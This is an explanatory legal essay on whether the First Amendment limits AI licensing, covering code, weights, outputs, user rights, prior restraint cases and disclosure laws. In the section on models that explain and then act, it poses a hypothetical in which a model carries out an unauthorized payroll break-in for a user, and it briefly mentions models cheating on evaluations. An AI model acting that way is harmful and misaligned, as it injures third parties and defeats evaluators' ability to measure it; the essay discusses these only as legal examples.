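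Courts also apply different degrees of protection. An ordinary safety rule for factories needs only a reasonable basis. Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule that burdens speech must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments usually win under the reasonable-basis standard and lose under strict scrutiny, so disputes over whether something "is speech" are often about which standard a court should apply.

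### Source code

Programmers write source code in languages such as Python, and other programmers can read it, criticize it and learn from it. A computer can also run it, and the program will work even if none of its users understand the code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for a course, but export rules restricted this. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does, which suggested intermediate scrutiny. The following year, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* showed that this may provide little protection. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was partly speech but upheld an order to take it down, because Congress had aimed the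 law at the unlocking, not any idea in the code.

A February 2026 ruling makes it harder to defend code as protected speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment covers some code but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The company lost because it had not said enough about what its files expressed. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the unanimous court rejected the claim that all code is protected and set out a five-factor test instead.

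In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The company had earlier told the justices that it wanted them to decide whether code is protected without "file-by-file" claims of expressiveness (*Application for Extension*, 2026). If they take the case and agree with the company, AI developers will benefit too.

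An engineer who publishes a readable training program to show colleagues a new method has a good free-speech claim under all of these rulings. The claim is much weaker against a rule that restricts the same program because running it produces a dangerous model.

### Weights

The legal status of weights matters most for open-weight models, since releasing one means publishing a very long list of numbers.

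Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms and discuss them with each other, but nobody uses individual weights to communicate. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights are speech in encoded form, so regulating them should require strict scrutiny. Developers choose the text that a model learns from, much as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis considers intermediate scrutiny enough for algorithms, because they mostly tell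 a machine how to do something.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued that weights can't be anyone's expression because no human writes them or can read them. Paradis replies that a digital photograph is also a string of meaningless numbers until software decodes it. This is a fair answer to the point about reading, but the comparison is otherwise limited. Decoding a photograph reproduces the picture someone chose to send, while running a model produces an answer that depends on the question and that the developer has usually never seen.

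The weights also can't be a compressed copy of most of the training text. The smaller model in the earlier compute example had 7 × 10^10 parameters and was trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the text takes up 60,000 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, more than 400 times as much. Paradis accepts that models abstract far more than ordinary compression does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference relevant. That may be right, though existing law doesn't clearly support protecting weights either.

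The February ruling suggests that a narrower claim might succeed. A university group that publishes a small model's weights so others can study how it represents ideas can show an expressive use, which would be harder for a company whose customers want a model to do their bookkeeping.

Even if weights aren't speech, the Constitution would still limit the government's reasons for restricting them. Ink isn't speech, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on only a few newspapers. A rule against publishing the weights of any model that criticizes the president would be unconstitutional for similar reasons. Whether weights are speech therefore matters most when the government wants to restrict them for a reason unrelated to opinions, such as preventing cyberattacks.

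As of June 2026, no court had ruled on whether AI models and their outputs are protected speech, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). The company that sued over the Anthropic export order could have raised the question but relied on the wording of export law instead.

### The developer's choices

A developer's best claim to be a speaker comes from its decisions about how a model should behave. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, as a newspaper does with its opinion pages.

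In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the goals of training and decides what a model will refuse to do. In 2024, for example, Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants the model to behave and why, is further evidence that some of these choices express values.

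In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The majority declined to rule on feeds that respond only to what users do. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block the state's limits on personalized feeds for children. He compared such a feed to a mirror of the user's interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. A chatbot that mostly follows its users' instructions looks more like such a feed than like a newspaper.

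Barthold replies that it is hopeless to measure how much human choice is enough. Jackson Pollock didn't control where every drop of paint fell, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. These examples show that the First Amendment can protect people who lack complete control over what they present. Neither quite fits a chatbot, though, because Pollock saw the finished painting before showing it and each library book has an author.

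It seems better to look at each of a developer's choices separately. The decision that a model should stay neutral on abortion, or argue like a conservative, is easy to recognize as editorial, while training in larger batches to save money is an engineering decision. A filter against nerve agent recipes falls somewhere between the two, but few developers would want to argue that removing it was part of their message. A licensing body that requires such a filter therefore faces a weaker free speech objection than one that requires a particular tone on politics.

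In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, groups supporting the company argued that making Claude express ideas it rejects would be compelled speech, as SAN reported. But Judge Lin's finding of retaliation depended on the company's public statements, so it doesn't settle whether Claude's answers are speech.

### Outputs

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son talked at length with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and then killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, as the Free Speech Center reported.

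The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that it had not explained how they were similar in the ways that matter, according to Courthouse News. She left open whether it could do so later. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Conway didn't need to explain why AI outputs might not be speech, but Salib does in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib argues that if an answer is speech, some speaker with rights must be communicating. The developer isn't, because it built a system that can say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought of and would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who doesn't speak through everything a child says. The user isn't communicating through the answer, because people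 ask questions to get something they didn't already have. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights come from the people in it.

This argument works well for an ordinary question and answer, but poorly for a chatbot that a political party has built to explain its manifesto. It also works less well when a user tells a chatbot to draft a letter opposing a new road, changes two paragraphs and sends it to the council. That user has adopted the words, and Mark and Scher argue that people keep their rights when they speak with the help of an unpredictable tool. Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for speech, which would give it some protection, but less than the speech itself.

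*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a general-purpose model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech and its users have little or no right to receive it. The paper accepts that some protection may apply when a developer directs a model to produce a particular message.

Their view would make safety rules much easier to defend. But if nobody had a speech right in a chatbot's answers, the government would also have much more freedom to order every chatbot to say that a past election was stolen. Barthold rightly stresses this danger, but it can be prevented without fully protecting everything a model writes. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, relies on the rights of the people who read the answers, and would forbid rules that favour one viewpoint even when they apply only to AI. He also points out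 that fraud, extortion and criminal solicitation remain unprotected when a machine produces them.

The next rulings will probably come from lawsuits over injuries. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* by the free speech group FIRE cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. FIRE compares these cases with one from 1991, when an appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guidebook. The court feared that liability would discourage authors from sharing practical knowledge. FIRE wants similar protection for AI that supplies information, but accepts that a model's other functions may call for different treatment.

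In one pending case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In October she told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

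### The user's right to receive information

Whether a model or its developer is a speaker may not matter much, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read and listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that addressees return a card requesting foreign communist propaganda before the Post Office would deliver it. The Court based its ruling on the requirement's effect on American readers, so the foreign publishers didn't need rights of their own.

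Barthold bases his main argument on these cases. He argues that if Americans may read propaganda from a hostile government, they may surely read what a chatbot writes, and that the government can't avoid the problem by acting against the supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller strictly liable for having an obscene book on the shelves, because booksellers afraid of liability would stock fewer lawful books for their customers.

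Atkinson and colleagues answer that a right to receive speech exists only if there is speech to receive. *Lamont* is consistent with this, because human beings wrote the propaganda. The case shows that readers can have a right to receive speech from a speaker who has no American rights, but not that they have one when there is no speaker. In her order, Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", but didn't decide whether the output was speech.

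Still, the users' claim is probably the best one against a refusal to license an ordinary chatbot. If the government banned a model that a million people use to read about history, medicine and politics, it would seem very odd for a court to ignore their loss because no human typed the answers. Salib, who rejects full protection for outputs, also thinks people have a First Amendment interest in listening to them. He and Barthold disagree mainly about how much the government must prove before it can override that interest.

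A court can recognize a right to listen and still uphold a restriction on it. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person. The Supreme Court acknowledged their First Amendment interest but let the government keep him out of the country. People who lose access to one model can also usually find similar information in another model or a library, which weakens their claim against a narrow restriction.

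### Research papers and safety reports

A paper that explains how to train a model is speech by any ordinary definition. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing such work as a classic prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify.

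Licensing proposals apply to models and mostly don't restrict research papers, but a condition attached to a license could. A regulator could probably require a developer to keep its weights secure. If it also barred the developer's scientists from publishing a new training method, it would turn a fairly defensible rule about a product into a direct restriction on scientific speech.

Licensing laws also require developers to write reports, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Atkinson and colleagues note that courts more readily allow the government to require factual disclosures in a commercial setting. A developer would have a weak objection to reporting how much compute it used, and a stronger one to publishing an opinion about whether its model is politically fair.

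### When a model explains and then acts

Many models now do more than write text, and courts have an established test for conduct that is partly expressive. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card, not for his opinion. Under the *O'Brien* test, a rule that incidentally restricts expression is valid if:

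1. the government has the constitutional power to make it;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
4. it restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The third condition often decides the case. Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag at a protest in 1984, and Texas prosecuted him to preserve the flag as a national symbol. That interest concerned the act's message, so the *O'Brien* test didn't apply and Johnson won.

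FIRE uses this test to argue that autonomy alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. An AI agent that writes to a senator, answers the staff's questions and keeps arguing for days is still engaging in political speech on behalf of its user. An agent that drives someone to Philadelphia is providing transport, even if it exchanges thousands of messages with maps and sensors on the way. The test is useful for sorting an agent's tasks because it depends on what the user asked the agent to do.

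Suppose a user asks a model how to break into a company's payroll system. The model explains the method and then, when the user gives it access to a computer, carries out the break-in.

| Part of the test | Rule against carrying out the break-in | Rule against explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Congress can protect computers used in interstate commerce | The same |
| Important interest | Preventing theft and disruption | The same |
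| Unrelated to suppressing expression | Yes, since the intrusion does the damage | Doubtful, since the danger comes from what the reader learns |
| No greater restriction than necessary | Likely, if the rule covers only break-ins that the system's owner has not authorized | A court may apply a stricter test before it gets this far |

The rule against the break-in should survive easily, but the rule against explaining how to do it is harder to defend. Paradis points out that appeals courts have often applied *O'Brien* to instructions for crimes such as making illegal drugs, which helps the government. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than *O'Brien* when a general law applied to people because of what they wanted to teach. It still upheld the law, because the people receiving the training belonged to terrorist groups. A textbook account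 of common security flaws would be much harder to ban than step-by-step help for someone who has announced a plan to rob the company.

A licensing decision usually covers both functions at once. If the body refuses the model because it can break into networks, it also stops the model from explaining history. The government could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let officials close an adult bookstore because prostitution was taking place there. The loss of the books was a side effect of a rule unrelated to them. But New York had to show only what was happening in the shop, whereas a licensing body often acts on a prediction. The developer also has a good argument under the fourth part of *O'Brien* if removing the model's access to outside tools would remove the danger, because the body could then approve the chatbot and withhold approval for the agent.

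### What a licensing law would touch

Registration raises few free-speech concerns because it doesn't delay a release. The concerns raised by an approval requirement depend on what the developer wants to release and why officials refuse approval.

| Possible speech | When a licensing law restricts it | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | When officials restrict its publication | Strong if people read it, but intermediate scrutiny if the rule targets what it does |
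| Weights | When a developer needs approval to publish them | Fairly weak for most models, better where researchers study the weights themselves |
| Developer's choices | When approval depends on how the model behaves | Strong for opinions and tone, weak for technical safeguards |
| Outputs | When a refusal prevents the model from answering | Disputed; strong if a person adopts the words or a developer planned the message |
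| Right to receive information | When users lose access | Moderate, and probably the best claim for an ordinary chatbot |
| Research papers | When a license condition bars publication | Very strong |
| An agent's actions | When approval depends on what the agent can do | Weak, unless the task is communication |

If a hosted model were refused a license, a challenge would rest mainly on the users' right to receive answers and on the developer's choices. Refusing a license for an open-weight model would also stop the developer from publishing the weights, so the developer could add a claim that the weights are protected speech. But the government would also have a stronger case, because publication is irreversible.

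Courts may avoid many of these questions. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale or ban of TikTok. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. A court could do the same with an AI licensing law, which would leave unsettled whether model weights and outputs are protected speech.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible approach for Congress. Clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review would make licensing fairer for developers even if judges later decide that weights aren't speech. Without these protections, courts that decide weights are speech could strike down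 the approval requirement just when the government needs it.

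## When approval before release is an unlawful prior restraint

If a court decides that releasing an AI model is at least partly speech, a rule requiring official approval first would be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction that stops expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. But they have upheld permit requirements for parades, rallies and film screenings, so an AI license would not be unlawful just because it is a prior restraint.

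### Why courts are harder on permits than on punishment

Until 1695, English printers needed a license for most of what they published. Parliament then let the licensing law lapse, and in the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as freedom from "previous restraints". Blackstone thought the government could still punish printers after publication, and it often did.

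The Supreme Court built on this idea in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it against the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. People the paper had defamed could still sue, but the state couldn't stop the next issue. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime.

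Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A temporary order kept the *Times* from publishing the documents for 15 days before the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. The majority agreed on little except that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart proposed the test that lawyers remember, under which the government can block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

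One reason for this severity is that a permit rule affects far more speech than a prosecution does. In the earlier invented example, developers submit 50 models, of which 2 are dangerous. After release, prosecutors must identify those two and prove a case for each. If every model needs approval and a review takes 30 days, the 48 safe models are also delayed, by a combined 1,440 days. An official can also refuse approval by doing nothing, in private and without a jury.

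Permits have an advantage for speakers, who learn in advance what is allowed. An AI company might well prefer a month's wait to a lawsuit or prosecution two years later. Punishment afterwards also works badly when nobody can undo the harm, which is the main argument for licensing AI. Hughes's troopship exception has the same rationale, since jailing the editor would not bring back the soldiers killed.

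### The tests for a lawful permit

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. The board could reject a film that was obscene or that, in its judgment, tended to corrupt morals or incite crime. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*, an entry in a university encyclopedia, describes the film as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland convicted Freedman even though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film.

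In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to sue while the film stayed off the screen. In the only reported case with known dates, the first court ruling took four months and final victory took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors would go to that trouble for one film. Justice William Brennan did not forbid advance review altogether. He required three safeguards:

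1. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short period set by law, the censor must either issue the license or go to court. Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The U.S. Supreme Court never defined "short" as a number of days, but in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) it rejected a Chicago ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

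Maryland rewrote its law to include prompt court review and to put the burden of proof on the board. Justice William O. Douglas had argued in *Freedman* that no censor is acceptable, however fast. When a challenge to the new law reached the U.S. Supreme Court, he objected that the cost and delay of fighting a refusal would still deter people. A majority never adopted his view, and the board lasted until 1981.

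A quick decision doesn't help much if officials can refuse for any reason they like. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide each year whether a newspaper could put its vending racks on city property. The mayor had to explain a refusal, but the ordinance set almost no limits on the reasons and let the mayor add any terms that seemed "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. An editor who needs the mayor's goodwill every year may drop a critical editorial, leaving no evidence for a court to review. A frontier developer that needs approval for a new model every few months would be under even more pressure to please the regulator.

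The U.S. Supreme Court is less strict about permits that don't depend on what the speaker wants to say. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. Officials had to decide within 28 days and could refuse only on 13 listed grounds, according to the Free Speech Center. A group that campaigned to legalize marijuana argued that the ordinance lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit doesn't need them. It does need adequate standards to guide the official's decision, and courts must be able to review that decision effectively, because an official can misuse even a neutral rule to silence someone.

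In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about licensing adult businesses, three justices thought the city had to decide on applications by a deadline and allow prompt court review, but did not have to go to court itself to defend a denial. They reasoned that the city was checking whether applicants qualified, not judging their books and films, and that a business unable to open without a license has a strong reason to sue. That reasoning applies much better to OpenAI or Google than to a university group with one small model.

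| What officials decide | Example | What the law must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone may publish certain information | Pentagon Papers | Proof of grave and nearly certain harm |
| Whether the content is acceptable | *Freedman* | Clear standards and all three safeguards |
| Whether a business that sells speech qualifies for a license | *FW/PBS* | Clear standards, a deadline and prompt court review |
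| Whether an event suits the time and place | *Thomas* | Adequate standards and effective court review |
| Whether something unrelated to expression is safe | Building permits | The ordinary rules of fair procedure |

In *Lakewood*, Brennan used building permits as his example of a rule that rarely serves as a tool of censorship, even though a newspaper needs one to build a printing plant. A government lawyer would say that licensing frontier models belongs in the same category, because the models also write software and analyse proteins. That argument is decent for a specialized model but weaker for a chatbot whose customers mostly want text, so a careful legislature would plan for one of the stricter categories.

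### Bernstein and the encryption license

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written up as a paper and as source code. Officials said that it was a munition and that he needed an export license even to discuss it online where foreigners might read it. He sued in 1995, and a trial judge ruled for him both before and after President Clinton moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department.

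On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher treated the license requirement as a prior restraint and found two main faults. First, officials had almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Second, officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not get a court to review the decision. The rules also would have let Bernstein mail a printed book of his code abroad, but not a disk containing the same text.

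Fletcher limited the ruling to source code that scientists use to exchange ideas, and did not decide whether object code deserves the same protection. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that Bernstein could not attack the whole licensing scheme as a restraint on speech, because people use encryption source code mainly to encrypt data.

The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the court could rule, and the case eventually ended without a new decision. The *Bernstein* opinion is well reasoned, and other judges may adopt its argument, but it doesn't bind them. People who cite it as proof that code is speech usually don't mention that it isn't binding.

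Its reasoning about discretion applies rather well to the export order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, which Commerce issued under a later version of the same regulations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes a closed process and criteria that the public has never seen. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the separate review framework had not appeared by October. A developer who could show that a model is speech would have a strong case against the order or the framework if either operated as a standing system of approval. Showing that would be harder than it was for Bernstein, whose readers could follow his code line by line.

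Officials can't avoid these rules by leaving out the formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it disliked, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission couldn't ban anything, but the Supreme Court still treated the scheme as unlawful censorship. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026) that in the spring the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied without testing whether it had to. To challenge such a refusal, a company would have to show that officials coerced it, which is hard when it has publicly thanked them for their cooperation.

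### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a court stopped a magazine from publishing dangerous technical information. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out from public sources and interviews how the main parts of a hydrogen bomb fit together. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print the result to criticize nuclear secrecy. Under what lawyers call the "born secret" rule, the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified file.

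Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since anyone building a bomb would still need rare materials and a large industrial effort. But he reasoned that a mistaken injunction would damage the magazine's rights, while a mistaken refusal could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that autumn. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

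In one respect, the government would have a better case against an open-weight model than it had against Morland. Someone who downloads a model that is good at hacking can start using it that day, whereas a reader of Morland's article still needed a factory to build the bomb. But the government's evidence would be weaker, because AI evaluators often disagree about what a model can do, while physicists knew that a hydrogen bomb works. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it counted cheating. The government would also struggle if a similar model were already available for download, since it dropped its case against Morland once the bomb information was in print.

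In their paper on licensing and secrecy for AI research, Mark and Scher found no clear precedent that a speculative risk, even one to human survival, justifies this kind of ban. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The government can now cite the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, though it is much weaker evidence about mass deaths than about hacking, where it is good evidence.

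### Two ways to write an approval law

How much the drafting matters is easiest to see with two invented laws. Both forbid a developer to release a frontier model without approval.

| Provision | Open-ended approval | Deadline and court order |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Release would not serve "the national interest" | Published tests show that the model gives substantial help with one of three listed kinds of attack |
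| Time limit | None | Officials clear the model or sue within 28 days |
| If officials do nothing | The developer must wait | The developer may release the model |
| Who must prove the case | The developer | The government |
| Role of the court | The developer may sue after a refusal, on the normal schedule | A judge rules within 14 days, and the model stays unreleased until then |

The open-ended law would fail every requirement in *Freedman*. It would probably fail the looser test in *Thomas* too, because "the national interest" is too vague for a court to check a refusal against. An official could hold back a model because it mocks the president and truthfully write that the national interest required it. Congress would gain very little from such wording and would risk having the whole law struck down.

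The law with a court order would pass *Thomas* easily. It would also have a fair chance under *Freedman*, because officials would have to act within 28 days, about half the time Chicago's film censors had, and the whole process would end within 42 days. A company could still argue that the grounds on which officials may refuse approval restrict speech too much, and the deadlines would not resolve that objection.

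Testing may take longer than 28 days. In the earlier staffing example, a proper review took ten people six weeks. In *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that cinemas schedule films well in advance and could submit them early enough for a final ruling before opening night. A developer could similarly give officials a nearly finished model two months before the planned launch. The 28 days would start when the developer submitted the final version, and officials would use them to check what had changed.

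The constitutional safeguards weaken protection against dangerous models. For catastrophic risks, it makes sense to have the developer prove that a model is safe, and to keep open weights unpublished if officials miss their deadline. Both rules would be hard to defend under *Freedman*. Congress could recover some of the lost protection by choosing carefully what the government has to prove. In the earlier example of a 20 percent chance that a model would help with a biological weapon, the government would win if it had to show only that the chance is above 10 percent. For open weights, Congress could also let a judge extend the wait once if the tests aren't finished. No court has ruled on either approach in this setting.

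The pending bills contain some of these protections, but their longest waits look legally risky. The American AI Security Act allows up to 60 days of review, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days before a company gets ordinary court review. If a court applied *Freedman*, the 60-day review would exceed the period struck down in the Chicago case, and the 45-day order would come close to it. If the court treated the reviews as content-neutral, either might survive.

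### Whether courts would accept approval at all

Mark and Scher call a licensing scheme a textbook "administrative" prior restraint, as opposed to a direct ban on publication. They think it can survive if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions and court review, and makes the government justify a refusal. They think a content-neutral scheme would not need these safeguards. That is slightly too generous, since *Thomas* still requires standards and effective court review. They expect courts to apply strict scrutiny to the parts of a safety test that concern content, such as instructions for making a pathogen. They believe the government could meet that test, partly because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was near.

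The conclusion of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) seems about right, though it comes from outside the legal mainstream. According to the publisher's page, the subject is beyond the supervising team's expertise and the analysis is a starting point for future work.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) is more confident. It defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, which would have stopped developers from releasing some frontier models unless they could exclude certain extreme dangers or guard against them. The essay compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. It argues that a state would go too far if it rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that nobody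 could meet. The comparison helps show that a safety rule can have a good enough reason. But a fire ban applies to everyone and requires no official to decide who may light a fire, so the comparison doesn't help much in working out what a permit system needs, such as a deadline for decisions, without which a law can fail even if its purpose is excellent.

The *Freedman* safeguards are the natural starting point for the First Amendment protections that Vagle wants in any licensing of weights, because courts know them and Congress can copy them almost word for word.

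Others think the safeguards don't address the main problem. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, argues that writing software is generally protected expression in America unless the author intends a crime. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, and Byrne answers that speech, unlike accounting fraud, is a constitutional right. He expects the evaluators to behave like the groups that pressed social media companies to remove posts. Adam Thierer, who opposes heavy AI regulation, suggests that government oversight of model releases could be a prior restraint, in an article reposted by the AI advocacy group Encode. The head of the free speech group FIRE fears, in The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online ‘safety’ trap* (2026), that a government able to switch off models will use that power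 on those that embarrass it.

Byrne's general rule goes further than the courts have. The appeals court that ruled against Defense Distributed in February 2026 refused to treat all code as protected speech, and *Freedman* let a state review films, which are far more clearly speech than model weights are. Byrne's worry about evaluators is better founded. An evaluator that starts by checking models for pathogen risks can move on to checking their opinions if the law doesn't prevent it, and employee-like access would make that harder for outsiders to notice. Mowshowitz also uses the words "prior restraint", but he supports formal review of the largest models if officials would find it hard to abuse.

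### Registration and reports as compelled speech

A rule that makes a company say something raises a different problem from a rule that makes it wait. Courts call this compelled speech, and the First Amendment limits it too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards that a court may apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the starting point, because an order to say something specific dictates content. Few laws survive it.
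- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest. The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose the possible court costs. Some judges now want to limit the *Zauderer* test to misleading advertisements like that one, while others still apply it to nutrition and safety warnings, among other disclosures.

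California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law as it took effect at the start of 2026. On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He found the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to remove bias from training data, but the remarks it relied on came from a supporter's testimony, and the law does not require developers to disclose anything about bias.

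Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than the test easiest for California to meet, because he thought AB 2013 was too far removed from misleading advertising. He held that it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary, but added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI appealed, and in June the appeal was still pending and the law was in force. Because the ruling only declined to block the law, it is weak support for disclosure requirements, especially given Bernal's warning.

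In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a trade association of internet companies challenged a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting duty because it made businesses give opinions about other people's speech and then act on them. It made no difference that the reports would go to state officials and not to the public. The judges also indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A few weeks later the same court blocked part of another California law, which made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

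Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about the product and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. Coleman (2026) similarly warned Kentucky legislators that courts often reject requirements to disclose subjective or editorial judgments.

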